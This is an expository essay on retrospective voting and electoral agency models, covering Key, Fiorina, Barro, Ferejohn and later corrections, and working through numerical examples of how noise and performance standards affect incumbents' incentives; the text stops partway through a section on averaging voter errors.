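# What retrospective voting requires voters to observe, and how it fails when the signals are noisy, slow or manipulated

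## Retrospective voting and what it asks voters to know

Retrospective voting is voting for or against an incumbent based on results during the term. For example, a voter might back the governing party because wages rose, or turn against it because a war went badly. According to *Quality Control*, a short book on experiments in the field, some scholars call this performance voting, and "economic voting" is the same behaviour applied only to the economy.

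Retrospective voting matters to democratic theory because most citizens know little about policy. Survey researchers of the 1950s and 1960s found voters ill informed and habitual in their choices, and it was hard to see how such people could control a government. Under retrospective voting, they could do so by leaving the choice of policy to politicians and judging the results. Walter Lippmann had put forward a version of this idea in 1925, when he described the essence of popular government as supporting the party in power in good times and the opposition in bad times. Starting in the 1970s, economists and political scientists such as Robert Barro turned the idea into political agency models, which are games in which voters use re-election to influence a politician whose conduct or character they cannot fully observe. Researchers can use these models to work out how much a voter who ignores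 policy still has to know.

### Key, Fiorina and the running tally

V. O. Key, an American political scientist, set out the modern form of the theory in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), a posthumous book arguing that "voters are not fools", a thesis he called perverse. He studied people who switched parties between one presidential election and the next. *Democracy for Realists* (Achen and Bartels 2016) recounts his finding that poorer people and blue-collar workers, who were likely to gain from the New Deal, were less likely than the wealthy to desert Franklin Roosevelt for the Republicans. Voters who approved of a president's performance tended to stay with his party, even in 1960, when the president himself was not on the ballot. Key concluded that the electorate mainly judges past performance and controls the future only by approving or disapproving of what has already happened.

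Morris Fiorina took the argument further in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). He wrote that citizens need not know a government's economic or foreign policies because they "need only calculate the changes in their own welfare". They can see that something is wrong if they have lost their jobs in a recession, sons have died in a foreign war, the streets are unsafe or the water is polluted. Fiorina thought this was good for leadership too, because a government judged on results is free to try new methods.

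He also proposed a new account of party loyalty. An older school, at the University of Michigan, regarded loyalty as an attachment that people form early in life and that colours what they see afterwards. Fiorina described it as "a running tally of retrospective evaluations" of the parties' promises and performance. A voter's leaning towards one party over another is then a sum:

leaning = experience with party 1 − experience with party 2 + initial bias

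Voters start with a bias for or against a party, which they pick up from parents and others before reaching voting age. Good years under the party add to their running score for it and bad years subtract from it, so they can remember the score without remembering the events behind it.

Later writers gave the tally a statistical form, which Bartels (2002) sets out in *Beyond the Running Tally*. The voter starts with an estimate of what a party is worth to him, and after each term he updates it to a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence. Each weight is a precision, the inverse of a variance, so erratic evidence counts for less. Suppose a voter rates a party at +2 with precision 3, and then experiences a term worth −2 with precision 1. His new rating is (3 × 2 − 1 × 2) / 4 = +1, so he still supports the party after a bad term. If luck had doubled the standard deviation of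 results, the precision of the evidence would have been 1/4 and his rating would have dropped only to about +1.7.

The same arithmetic yields a test of whether voters keep an honest tally. Suppose a second voter began at −2 with the same precision and reads the term in the same way. He stays at −2, and the distance between the two voters shrinks from 4 to 3. People who agree about the evidence should therefore move closer together. Bartels used surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, and found that on dozens of questions, earlier party loyalty still predicted later opinions after he had allowed for earlier opinions. Alan Gerber and Donald Green had suggested that such differences could arise without bias because partisans want different things, just as students who dislike Mexican food can rate the canteen poorly on taco day without misperceiving the tacos. But Bartels also found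 partisan differences in answers to plain factual questions, such as whether inflation had gone up or down, and a difference in values cannot explain those. A tally that contains some loyalty can still move with events, but it moves less than it should, so a politician with loyal supporters has less to fear from a bad record.

Few dispute that voters respond to results. In 1971, Gerald Kramer reported that national economic fluctuations accounted for roughly half the variance in the vote for the House of Representatives across 34 elections between 1896 and 1964. This correlation is strong, but it shows only that voters react to the economy. Political agency models were built to settle whether that reaction makes governments behave better.

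### Voters as principals, politicians as agents

The models use terms from the economics of contracts. A *principal* wants a job done and an *agent* does it. When the residents of a state elect a governor to look after its roads, the residents are the principal and the governor is their agent. *Moral hazard* is the risk that an incumbent may serve himself because voters cannot see his conduct, as when a governor gives a bridge contract to a friend and voters see only the bridge. *Adverse selection* arises because voters cannot see which politicians are competent or share their interests, as when two candidates each promise a sound budget but only one knows how to prepare one.

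Elections can help with both. *Discipline* is the improvement in an incumbent's conduct because he wants to be re-elected. For example, the governor turns his friend away because voters might remove him over an overpriced bridge. *Selection* is the improvement in who holds office when voters keep good politicians and remove bad ones, as when they vote out a governor who bungles every project and elect a better manager.

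Voters must rely on a *signal*, which is anything they observe before the election that depends on the incumbent's conduct or type, such as how long their drive to work takes. Signals contain *noise*, which is variation the incumbent did not cause. For example, a wet winter can delay roadworks under any governor. Noise is usually measured by its standard deviation, σ. A *performance standard*, K, is the lowest level of observed results at which voters will re-elect the incumbent, such as a drive that has become at least ten minutes shorter.

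Discipline and selection correspond to two versions of the theory that Fiorina distinguished, as Campbell, Dettrey and Yin explain in *The Theory of Conditional Retrospective Voting*. In the version he associated with Key, voters treat an election as a referendum, rewarding success and punishing failure. In the other, which goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, voters look at the past because it is an easy and fairly reliable way to predict what the parties will do next. Fiorina's data favoured Downs's version, since people's votes depended heavily on expectations about the future that rested on judgments of the past. Formal theorists have since modelled each mechanism. John Ferejohn's 1986 model covers discipline alone, and James Fearon has questioned whether voters who care about selection can also commit to punishing failure.

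### When an incumbent serves voters

It makes no difference to an incumbent whether voters are punishing him for his past conduct or using it to forecast his future performance. He wants to know how his conduct will change his chance of winning. Scott Ashworth's 2012 review of research on electoral accountability reduces the incumbent's decision to one inequality.

Let B be the value of re-election, everything the incumbent gains by winning again, and let b be the temptation, what he gains now by acting against voters. If he behaves well he forgoes b, and his expected payoff is

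B × Pr(re-elect | good conduct)

If he behaves badly he pockets b and still has some chance of winning, so his expected payoff is

b + B × Pr(re-elect | bad conduct)

He serves voters only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

B [Pr(re-elect | good conduct) − Pr(re-elect | bad conduct)] ≥ b

Suppose a governor values another term at 100 and a contract for his friend at 30. Voters re-elect him if unemployment fell during his term, which happens 70 percent of the time if he governs well and 35 percent of the time if he favours his friend. Governing well therefore raises his chance of re-election by 35 percentage points, which is worth 35 to him. This exceeds 30, so he refuses the contract. If the contract were worth 40 to him, he would sign it.

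Elections discipline a governor only to the extent that behaving well raises his chance of re-election. A popular governor who wins 90 percent of the time when he behaves and 85 percent when he does not will take the bribe, because honesty raises his chance by only 5 percentage points. An unpopular governor with chances of 50 and 15 percent has the same incentive as the governor in the example, since the difference is again 35 points. A high re-election rate is therefore poor evidence of whether elections discipline governors.

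If voters learn only whether unemployment fell, no voting rule can make the chance of re-election differ by more than 0.35 between good and bad conduct. Re-electing everyone or no one gives a difference of zero. The *total variation distance*, D, is the largest difference that any voting rule based on a given signal can create. Here D is 0.35, and raising it requires a better signal.

The two remaining quantities, B and b, have little to do with what voters know. Strict rules on public contracts would lower b, and a more attractive office would raise B. When b is larger than B, even perfectly informed voters fail, since the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. B can fall to zero if neither the incumbent nor his party has a future to protect. Key noticed this in the one-party American South of the 1940s. Loose factions formed and dissolved within the Democratic Party, and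 new candidates denied any connection with the previous administration, so voters often had nobody to reward or punish.

### What voters must be able to observe

Healy and Malhotra (2013), in *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered*, conclude from existing research that retrospective voters sometimes, but not always, give politicians effective incentives. The inequality helps to show where these incentives fail. Voters who judge by results can create them only if the difference between the two re-election chances is large enough, which depends on five requirements.

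1. Results are visible before the vote. Suppose the unemployment figures sometimes arrive too late, and voters then choose without regard to conduct. The difference of 0.35 shrinks in proportion, and the governor stays honest only if the figures arrive in time in at least six terms out of seven.
2. Results depend on the incumbent's conduct. In a state whose employment follows world trade, unemployment might fall in 52 percent of terms under good conduct and 48 percent under bad. Honesty is then worth 4 to the governor, against a temptation of 30.
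3. Voters can separate the incumbent's part from chance. If they compared their state with its neighbours, and so removed swings common to the whole region, a good governor might pass the test in 80 percent of terms and a bad one in 30 percent. The difference would rise to 0.5 with no change in what governors can do.
4. Voters share a standard. If three equal regions each vote on how well the governor treats that region alone, he needs only two of them. He can neglect the third, and each region has reason to settle for less rather than be the one he leaves out.
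5. The incumbent cannot raise the signal without raising welfare. A corrupt governor who puts the jobless on a temporary payroll before each election might get unemployment to fall in 65 percent of terms. The difference drops to 0.05.

Key acknowledged that voters vary enormously in their attention and information, and therefore in what they think has happened, but he did not pursue the point. Fiorina mostly assumed that people notice harm when it comes. Achen and Bartels dispute this for several of Fiorina's own examples. People cannot directly sense most serious environmental hazards, and when staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of hazards with that of experts, they found little correlation. Majorities in Gallup polls typically said that crime was rising even when it had levelled off at very low rates.

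Voters can misjudge even the economy, although governments measure it constantly and newspapers print the results. James Stimson has argued that individuals err but the public's net perception is accurate. Achen and Bartels dispute this, citing work Stimson co-wrote that found a correlation of 0.54 between the public's view of recent business conditions and the previous year's income growth. Income growth therefore explains less than 30 percent of the variation in that view, though some of the rest may reflect real conditions other than income. Still, averaging people's views removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person, not those they share. In 1992, gloomy coverage of an improving economy misled many Americans at once and probably contributed to the defeat of George H. W. Bush.

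The earlier writers paid more attention to responsibility. Fiorina remarked that the appeal of his theory depends on voters doing "a passable job of attributing responsibility", though his short discussion dealt mainly with divided government and the role of parties. Key had judged voters much more harshly in the 1942 edition of his textbook. He observed that they seemed to have punished governments for bad times even before Washington could do much about the economy, and he wondered whether they were merely striking at a scapegoat. President James Buchanan had likewise protested after the Panic of 1857 that his administration was no more responsible for the low price of iron than for the motions of a comet.

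Voters distinguish to some degree between what a candidate or party is responsible for and what it is not. Mark Peffley's article *The voter as juror* reviewed surveys on economic voting and found that Key's theory needed revision because it assumes that voters hold the governing party responsible for every economic fluctuation. Campbell and colleagues examined American presidential elections since 1948 and individual survey responses since 1972, and found that judgments of the outgoing administration counted for significantly more when the president himself was running than when his party had put up a successor. Helmut Norpoth had found a starker contrast when he looked at the economy alone. Between 1872 and 2000, it was related to the vote in 22 elections with a sitting president on the ballot, but not in the 10 without one. It is sensible to judge successors less by a government they did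 not run, but this means that a party has less to lose from the record of a president in his final term than if he were standing again. The president himself has no re-election to lose.

Attribution, in the sense of deciding who was in charge, is still a smaller task than the third requirement, which is to judge how much of a result came from conduct and how much from luck. Key and Fiorina knew that luck affects elections. The formal models added that politicians have less reason to make an effort when luck decides more of the outcome. Achen and Bartels complain that few scholars, even among formal theorists, have asked how large the random part is.

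In the models, voters also need a common standard for judging incumbents. Key and Fiorina wrote of "the electorate" as if it were one judge, but Douglas Hibbs, whom Achen and Bartels cite, pointed out that incumbents who face voters with different standards can play those voters off against each other and may escape discipline altogether.

Key came closest to the later work in what he wrote about manipulation. "The voice of the people is but an echo", he wrote, in a passage that John Zaller's *Epilogue* on elite influence over public opinion takes as its epigraph. Key thought the voters' verdict could only reflect the alternatives and outlooks that candidates and parties had put before them. His concern was the poor quality of what politicians offered. The agency models add a motive for manipulation that retrospective voting itself creates. Once a governor knows that voters judge him by unemployment,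 he gains from any action that lowers the published figure, even if it finds nobody lasting work.

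## Setting a performance standard when voters see results but not conduct

The voters in the governor example re-elected him whenever unemployment fell. They could have asked for more, such as a fall of two percentage points, or for less. In *The Control of Politicians* (Barro 1973) and *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986), voters choose the performance standard, knowing that the incumbent will respond to it. Barro assumes that voters see everything the incumbent does, while Ferejohn assumes that they see only how well off they are. Ferejohn's model can therefore show how much worse off voters are when they can't see the incumbent's conduct.

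### Barro's voters see conduct

Barro imagined citizens with the same tastes and incomes, who therefore agree on how much the government should spend. The incumbent wants to spend more because he can overpay contractors and get part of the excess back, for example as campaign contributions or as business for his law firm. Voters see exactly how much the government spends, so they set a ceiling and re-elect him only if he keeps to it.

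How low can they set it? Let M be the most the incumbent could take in one term and m the amount he can take while respecting the ceiling. S is his salary, w is what he would earn outside politics, and δ is his discount factor, the value to him today of one unit of income a term from now. Keeping to the ceiling costs him M − m. Losing office costs him δ(M + S − w), because if he won he could take M once in the next term and then leave. Voters can tighten the ceiling until the two amounts are equal:

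M − m = δ(M + S − w)

If the salary equals outside pay, m = (1 − δ)M. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year and four-year terms, δ is about 0.82, so the incumbent keeps 18 percent of what he could have taken. With two-year terms, δ rises to about 0.90 and he keeps only about 10 percent. If voters tried to push him lower, he would take M and accept defeat, so even voters who see everything have to leave him something. In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2017) says the main idea of both models is that voters give the politician just enough rents (income above what he needs to stay in the job) for the threat of removal to restrain him. A higher salary also helps voters, since he loses more if defeated.

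The threat fails in a politician's last term, when he has no re-election to lose and takes M. In Barro's solution, voters still keep control in earlier terms. They always set the ceiling so that he is just willing to continue, which makes the next term worth what he would get by taking M and leaving. The ceiling is therefore the same whether he has two terms left or ten. Ferejohn objected that voters would not re-elect someone they knew was entering his last term. The term before it would then become his last, and he would take M in that term. Voters would foresee this too, and by the same reasoning control would fail in every earlier term, back to the first.

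Barro noted that voters would prefer candidates with longer careers ahead of them, and that voting on those grounds would weaken their control over performance. He suggested that the state could make a pension depend on good conduct in the final term, or that a political party could reward such conduct with a later appointment. He also concluded that term limits are undesirable because they bring the last term closer. Smart and Sturm (2013) later argued that a two-term limit can be attractive because it lowers the value of re-election and so changes how politicians behave in their first term.

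### Ferejohn's voters see only results

Ferejohn avoided a last term in his model by assuming that the game goes on forever. He suggested thinking of the competitors as parties, which outlast their officeholders and have to discipline them internally. Campaign promises do not matter in the model because all politicians have the same abilities and preferences, and none can commit to keeping a promise. Challengers matter only because voters can replace the incumbent with one of them.

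Each term has four steps.

1. The incumbent privately learns θ, a number that measures how favourable circumstances are.
2. He chooses his effort, a, and pays the cost of it.
3. Voters see their own welfare, which is the product aθ. They do not see a or θ.
4. They re-elect him if aθ is at least K. Otherwise an identical politician replaces him.

Suppose a state's economy depends on one export, and its governor knows early on whether world demand is strong but voters do not. If incomes grow modestly, the governor may have worked hard in a slump or done very little in a boom.

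An incumbent who wants to reach the standard needs effort of K/θ. He never does more, because extra effort costs him something and gains him nothing. When circumstances are good he can reach K cheaply, and when they are poor it may cost him more than the office is worth. If each unit of effort costs him one unit of payoff, he makes the effort only when

K/θ ≤ B

where B, as before, is the value of re-election. This gives a cutoff, θ* = K/B. Above it he chooses a = K/θ and wins; below it he chooses a = 0 and loses.

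This is the inequality from the previous section without the uncertainty. The temptation b is the effort the incumbent could save, K/θ. Because he knows θ before he acts, he is certain to win if he makes the effort and certain to lose if he does not, so the difference between his chances of winning in the two cases is 1. Noise that he could not foresee would shrink that difference.

Voters can set the standard K too high or too low. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, holding office is worth W = 1 per term, δ = 0.9, and a defeated politician never returns. If voters set a constant standard of 0.81, the incumbent tries only in the best tenth of circumstances. Otherwise he does no work during the term and is voted out. Voters get an average of 0.08 per term. If they set the standard at 0.23, he wins 90 percent of the time, mostly with little effort, and they get an average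 of 0.20.

Ferejohn's rule lies between these. If voters take B as given, their expected welfare is the standard multiplied by the chance that the incumbent meets it:

K × (1 − K/B)

This is largest when K = B/2, so θ* = 1/2. The incumbent then tries only in the better half of circumstances.

It remains to find B. Let V be what holding office is worth to the incumbent at the start of a term, before he learns θ. Re-election brings him V one term later, so B = 0.9V and K = 0.45V. His effort averages K × ln 2, or 0.693K, once the terms in which he does nothing are included. He keeps office half the time. So

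V = 1 − 0.693K + 0.5 × 0.9V

Putting in K = 0.45V gives V ≈ 1.16, B ≈ 1.04 and K ≈ 0.52. Voters receive 0.52 in half of all terms and nothing in the others, an average of about 0.26. (Ferejohn's own example caps effort at 1, which would hold K at 0.5 and the average at 0.25.)

### What hidden circumstances cost voters

Now suppose voters could see effort and required the same amount, e, in every term. An incumbent who complied would receive 1 − e in each term, worth 10 × (1 − e) in total when δ = 0.9. If he did nothing, he would receive 1 and lose office. He would comply as long as 10 × (1 − e) was at least 1, so voters could require effort of 0.9. Since θ averages 0.5, their welfare would average 0.45.

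Voters' welfare therefore falls by about 42 percent, from 0.45 to 0.26, when they observe results instead of effort. Ferejohn does not give these figures; they are calculated here from his assumptions. The comparison probably understates the loss from ignorance, because voters who could see both θ and effort could demand more work in the terms when work is most productive.

Some of the lost effort comes from hard times. At θ = 0.4 the incumbent would need effort of 1.31 to reach the standard, which is more than re-election is worth to him, so he does nothing. Effort is also lost in good times, because he can reach the standard with less work. He supplies 0.87 at θ = 0.6 but only 0.52 at θ = 1. His effort averages 0.36 over all terms, compared with 0.9 when voters can see it.

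Voters in this example also remove half of all incumbents, even though their successors are no better. Voters cannot accept bad circumstances as an excuse, because they cannot tell bad circumstances from idleness and incumbents would always offer the excuse if it worked.

The threat to remove an incumbent who has failed is credible because all politicians are assumed to be the same, so voters do equally well whether they keep him or replace him. Since they are indifferent when they vote, they may as well follow the rule they started with. Once politicians differ, voters have a reason to depart from that rule.

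### Why the standard should become more lenient

Ferejohn's conclusion that voters should use the same standard in every term is wrong, though it stood for decades in a heavily cited article. In the example, a constant standard of 0.43 would give voters an average of about 0.275, more than the 0.261 they get from his standard of 0.52.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment that shares the title of the article it corrects, found that Ferejohn mistakenly chose each term's standard by considering only its effect on effort in that term. A standard also affects effort in earlier terms. If the standard in term five is strict, an incumbent in term four can expect less from another term, so re-election is worth less to him and he works less in term four. The same is true of incumbents in terms one to three.

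Lowering K slightly from Ferejohn's standard makes almost no difference to voters' welfare in that term, because K is already at its best level for the term, but it raises effort in every earlier term. Voters should therefore relax every standard except the first, which has no earlier terms to affect. They should relax later standards further, because more terms come before them.

Gieczewski and Li solved the uniform case exactly. The cutoff θ* starts at 0.5, falls to 0.379 and then 0.338, and approaches 0.318. Their formulas, with W = 1 and δ = 0.9, give the rest of the table below.

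| Term | Cutoff θ* | Standard K | Chance of re-election | Voters' expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 62% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 66% | 0.28 |
| Long run | 0.32 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.27 |

The first standard is higher than Ferejohn's 0.52. An incumbent who expects lenient treatment later values re-election more, so voters can ask more of him from the start. Over the whole sequence, with later terms discounted at the same rate, voters average about 0.278, which is 6 percent more than under Ferejohn's rule and only about 1 percent more than under the best constant standard. The correction changes the shape of the rule much more than what voters can achieve, and most of the gap between 0.26 and 0.45 remains.

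In Gieczewski and Li's model, incumbents facing the softer standards become more likely to win re-election and do less to earn it, yet voters are better off than if they had stayed strict. A rising re-election rate therefore does not necessarily mean that voters are worse off. Gieczewski and Li compare the pattern to "democratic fatigue", a decline in accountability that writers usually regard as a loss for voters.

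Voters have to keep to the plan, even though by the third term they would prefer to abandon the promised leniency and return to the strict standard of the first. If they could commit only one term at a time, they would end up with Ferejohn's constant standard. Gieczewski and Li note that Barro's solution also needs this limited kind of commitment.

Two of Ferejohn's other conclusions still hold under some assumptions after the correction, though his proofs do not. The first is that voters have more control when office is more valuable. In the uniform example, without a cap on effort, doubling W doubles the standard they can set. The second is that voters have less control when a defeated politician has a good chance of returning to office, because losing then matters less to the politician. Ferejohn therefore thought that two-party competition serves voters badly. If a beaten party returns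 as soon as its rival fails, his rule gives a standard of only 0.34 in the example, and voters' welfare drops from 0.26 to 0.17.

### Judging the whole record

Under all these rules, voters look only at the current term. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2025) found in *Political accountability under moral hazard* that voters might do better if they remembered earlier terms too. Their model keeps Ferejohn's main assumptions but simplifies circumstances to good or bad. An incumbent always fails in bad circumstances, but succeeds in good ones if he makes the effort that voters expect.

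When effort is easy enough for politicians and they care enough about the future, voters get the best possible result by removing anyone who fails. Otherwise the best rule depends on the politician's record. In the 2022 working version of the article, Acharya and colleagues track one number for each politician, the expected value of the rest of his career, which rises after a success and falls after a failure. A newcomer starts at the lowest value, and voters remove him if he fails in his first term. After a run of successes he can survive a failure, and after a long enough run voters keep him permanently.

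They simulate careers in which circumstances are good 80 percent of the time, δ is 0.85, and the burden of full effort equals 90 percent of the value of a term in office. Their formulas imply that a politician with four straight successes survives a failure 36 percent of the time. After eight straight successes he is certain to survive one failure, and after eighteen he keeps his office for life and stops making any effort. The prospect of this security leads a first-term politician to make full effort, compared with 94 percent of full effort under the best rule that ignores earlier terms.

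Voters keep a politician who has stopped working because, if they broke their promise to do so, later politicians would expect no reward and do nothing either. Carrying out this threat would hurt the voters themselves, and Acharya and colleagues accept that voters might prefer to renegotiate. In a version of the model where voters refuse to let their prospects fall below some floor, no politician ever becomes completely safe, but politicians still become more secure as they succeed.

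Voters have to remember more under this rule, though perhaps less than it first seems, because a single score can stand in for the whole record, as in Fiorina's running tally. But they would all have to keep the same score and update it in a particular way.

Re-election rates fit the pattern loosely. Acharya and colleagues show that between 1946 and 1984, first-term members of the US House of Representatives were the most vulnerable, with a similar pattern in Norway and the United Kingdom. They caution that there are other possible explanations. Politicians may also become safer as they gain seniority, skill or a loyal following, and weaker politicians lose early.

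### Voters who judge only their own share

So far all voters have wanted the same thing. Ferejohn also considered an electorate in which each voter cares only about his own share of what the government produces, and the incumbent decides how to divide it. These voters lose all control over the incumbent.

Suppose each of the three regions in the earlier example demands 0.2 in return for its votes. The incumbent produces 0.4, just enough to satisfy two of them. The third would have done better by asking for 0.19, because the incumbent would then have chosen it over one of the others. But the region left out could then ask for 0.18. The only stable outcome is that every region demands nothing and the incumbent makes no effort.

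A challenger cannot help these voters by promising a better deal, because nobody would believe him. Once in office, he would face the same divided voters and have the same reason to do nothing.

Voters can recover the control they had as a united electorate if they all judge the incumbent by total output, which political scientists call sociotropic voting. A voter in a prosperous region would then vote against a governor who had let the state as a whole decline. How the incumbent divides the output no longer affects his chances of re-election, so he cannot make up for a low total by favouring one region. In the uniform example, voters can again set a standard of 0.52.

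Ferejohn thought this might explain why surveys found so many people voting on the state of the nation instead of their own finances. He admitted that his model does not show how voters would come to agree on a measure. Some would prefer one that favoured them, and candidates would try to draw groups away from the common standard by offering them special treatment.

Voters lose all control only if the incumbent can divide everything he produces among them. He cannot give clean air to two regions and withhold it from a third between them. But many government benefits do go to particular places and groups, and for these the result is a problem for Fiorina's claim that voters need to track only their own welfare. A voter who uses an aggregate standard has to know how everyone else is doing. He knows when he loses his own job, but he needs statistics, or someone who reports them, to know what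 happened to employment in the whole state.

### What the model takes for granted

Ferejohn's voters do not follow policy and cannot observe effort, but they measure their welfare exactly before they vote. They therefore notice if the incumbent falls just short of K, and they never remove him by mistake if he reaches it.

Voters also know how circumstances are distributed, though they never see the circumstances of any particular term. To choose K, they need to know this distribution, the value of office, the cost of effort and the weight that politicians put on the future. Mistakes about the distribution can leave voters much worse off. Suppose they set K at 0.52 because they believe that θ ranges from 0 to 1, but the economy has weakened and θ now ranges only from 0 to 0.5. Even in the best circumstances, the incumbent would need effort of 1.04 to meet the standard. Re-election into such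 a job is worth only 0.9 to him, so he never tries, and voters get nothing. A standard of 0.26 would have given them 0.13 per term.

Setting the standard too low does less harm. If θ actually ranges from 0 to 2, a standard of 0.52 is too easy, but the incumbent meets it about 87 percent of the time. Voters then receive 0.45 on average, compared with 0.52 under Ferejohn's rule for the true range. Voters who are unsure how much is possible therefore have some reason to set the standard low.

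Ferejohn considered adding a disturbance that occurs after the incumbent has chosen his effort, so that even a hard-working incumbent could not be sure of winning. He agreed this might be more realistic, but left it out because he thought it would give no further insight into how incumbents or voters behave.

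## How random noise weakens the incentive to serve voters

Adding the disturbance that Ferejohn left out changes how incumbents behave. Suppose a governor has to plan his term before he knows whether a drought or an export boom is coming. Hard work cannot guarantee his re-election, and he might win even if he does nothing. He works only to the extent that effort improves his chances, and effort improves them less when the results are noisier.

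An incumbent's response to noise depends on whether he is choosing an amount or making a yes-or-no decision. More noise leads him to spend somewhat fewer hours on road repairs. But if he is deciding whether to give a friend the bridge contract, he may stay honest as noise grows until it passes a certain level, and then give the friend the contract every time.

### Effort that varies by degrees

Economists usually study effort of this kind with a career-concerns model, in which people work hard now to influence what others will think of their ability. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999) developed the model for managers who have no contract tying pay to results. Employers learn about a manager's ability from his performance and base his wage on what they expect him to produce, so he has a reason to perform well. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de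 Mesquita and Friedenberg 2017) applies the same reasoning to an incumbent carrying out a new policy. He knows how hard he is working but not how good his idea is, and voters know neither.

In the simplest version, three things add up to the result that voters see:

result = effort + ability + noise

Ability and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σability and σnoise. The game has two terms.

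1. The incumbent chooses his effort, a, before he knows his ability or the noise.
2. Voters see the result but none of its three parts.
3. They re-elect him or choose a challenger, whose expected ability is zero.
4. The winner makes no effort in the last term because he has no further election to win.

Since neither candidate will work in the last term, voters want the abler one. They keep the incumbent if the result exceeds the effort they expect him to have made, because he is then probably abler than average. The performance standard K is therefore the expected effort. Unlike Ferejohn's indifferent voters, these voters have a positive reason to follow their rule.

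The incumbent wins if a + ability + noise is at least K. Write s for the combined standard deviation of ability and noise, √(σ²ability + σ²noise). His chance of winning is Φ((a − K)/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A little extra effort raises that chance at the rate φ((a − K)/s)/s, where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. He adds effort until this gain, multiplied by the value of re-election B, equals the marginal cost of effort, c′(a). In equilibrium voters expect the effort he actually makes, so a = K and

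c′(a) = Bφ(0)/√(σ²ability + σ²noise)

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, derive this condition with B set to 1. The table also uses B = 1, with an effort cost of a²/2 and σability = 1. Marginal cost is then a, and φ(0) is about 0.40. The figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real electorate.

| σnoise | Effort | Share of effort without noise |
|---|---|---|
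| 0 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 10% |

Once noise is large compared with differences in ability, doubling it roughly halves the incumbent's effort. Effort never reaches zero, because its marginal cost starts at zero and a little work always improves his chances slightly. If the marginal cost started at 0.05 instead, he would stop working altogether once σnoise reached about 7.9.

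Even without noise, the incumbent works less than voters would like. Each unit of effort is worth one unit to voters, so the ideal level in this example is 1, but he supplies only 0.40. He does not know his own ability, so to him it is another random influence on the result. If σability were 3 and there were no noise, his effort would again be only 0.13.

The re-election rate is 50 percent in every row because half of all incumbents appear above average, whether through ability or luck. Voters allow for the incumbent's work when they judge his ability, so it does not fool them. He still has to do it, because they would mistake any shortfall for lack of ability. Work done to look able may not be useful, and Holmström found that career motives can do harm as well as good. This waste is part of the problem of signal jamming.

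*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's treatment of normally distributed ability and finds the results qualitatively unchanged. The election formula depends only on the steps above.

Alesina and Tabellini compare the politician with a senior official, such as a central banker, who wants his peers to think well of his ability. If being thought one unit more able is worth 1 to him, his effort in the same example is 1 without noise, 0.5 when σnoise is 1, 0.1 when it is 3, and 0.01 when it is 10. Noise weakens his incentive faster than the politician's. His peers give little weight to a noisy record, so he can do little to change their estimate of his ability. Voters discount a noisy record too, but a politician only needs to be judged above average, and discounting moves estimates closer to the average without moving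 any across it.

Greater uncertainty about ability makes the banker work harder, because his results become a better guide to his talent, but it makes the politician work less, because the election depends more on chance.

### A choice between good and bad conduct

By Ashworth's inequality, good conduct has to raise the governor's chance of re-election by at least b/B. No voting rule can make it do so by more than the total variation distance D, so discipline requires

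D ≥ b/B

No re-election rule can do better than D. Suppose voters learn whether unemployment fell, held steady or rose. The chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent under good conduct, and 20, 30 and 50 percent under bad. Re-electing the governor only when unemployment falls makes his chance of winning 0.3 higher under good conduct than under bad. Re-electing him when it holds steady as well adds 0.3 to his chance in both cases, so the difference remains 0.3. If voters also re-elected him when it rose, he would always win and the difference would disappear. The largest possible difference is D, which voters create by re-electing him after every result that good conduct makes more likely and removing him after every result that bad conduct makes more likely.

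Now suppose that voters see the exact change in unemployment. Governing well improves it by Δ, on average, and noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The possible results form two bell curves of the same width, one for each kind of conduct, with their centres Δ apart. The curves cross halfway between the centres, so the best standard K is the midpoint. A good governor passes it with probability Φ(Δ/2σ) and a bad one with probability 1 − Φ(Δ/2σ), which gives

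D = 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1

The next table uses this formula with Δ = 1, which could stand for one percentage point of unemployment. As before, the figures come from the model rather than from data.

| σ | Re-elected after good conduct | Re-elected after bad conduct | D | Largest temptation resisted if B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 | 38 |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 0.13 | 13 |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 0.04 | 4 |

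The governor who values another term at 100 and the contract for his friend at 30 will refuse the contract only if D is at least 0.30. If σ is 1, he refuses, because voters can make honesty worth 38 to him. If σ is 3, honesty is worth at most 13, so he signs. A suitable standard keeps him completely honest until σ passes about 1.3 percentage points, after which no standard affects what he does.

As noise increases, D shrinks at much the same rate as effort did in the first table, but the governor's conduct changes abruptly because he either signs the contract or doesn't. If governors face different temptations, their average conduct still changes smoothly. Suppose their temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and each values re-election at 100. Voters can then discipline at most 38 percent of them when σ is 1, 13 percent when it is 3, and 4 percent when it is 10.

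Voters cannot make up for noise by setting a higher standard. In the example, bad conduct yields an average result of 0 and good conduct an average of 1, so the best standard is K = 0.5. If voters raise K to 2 when σ is 1, the difference in re-election chances between good and bad governors falls from 0.38 to 0.14, because even good governors usually fail. When σ is 10, the difference is about 0.04 at either standard. The choice of K matters less in noisy conditions because no value of K produces a large difference.

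Making office more valuable would keep this governor honest, but B would have to rise from 100 to about 227 when σ is 3 and to about 752 when σ is 10.

### Errors that cancel and shocks that do not

The argument so far assumes that all voters see the same signal, as if a single voter decided the election. In practice, voters form different impressions of the same governor because one person's street gets repaired while another's factory closes. A large electorate can average out these differences.

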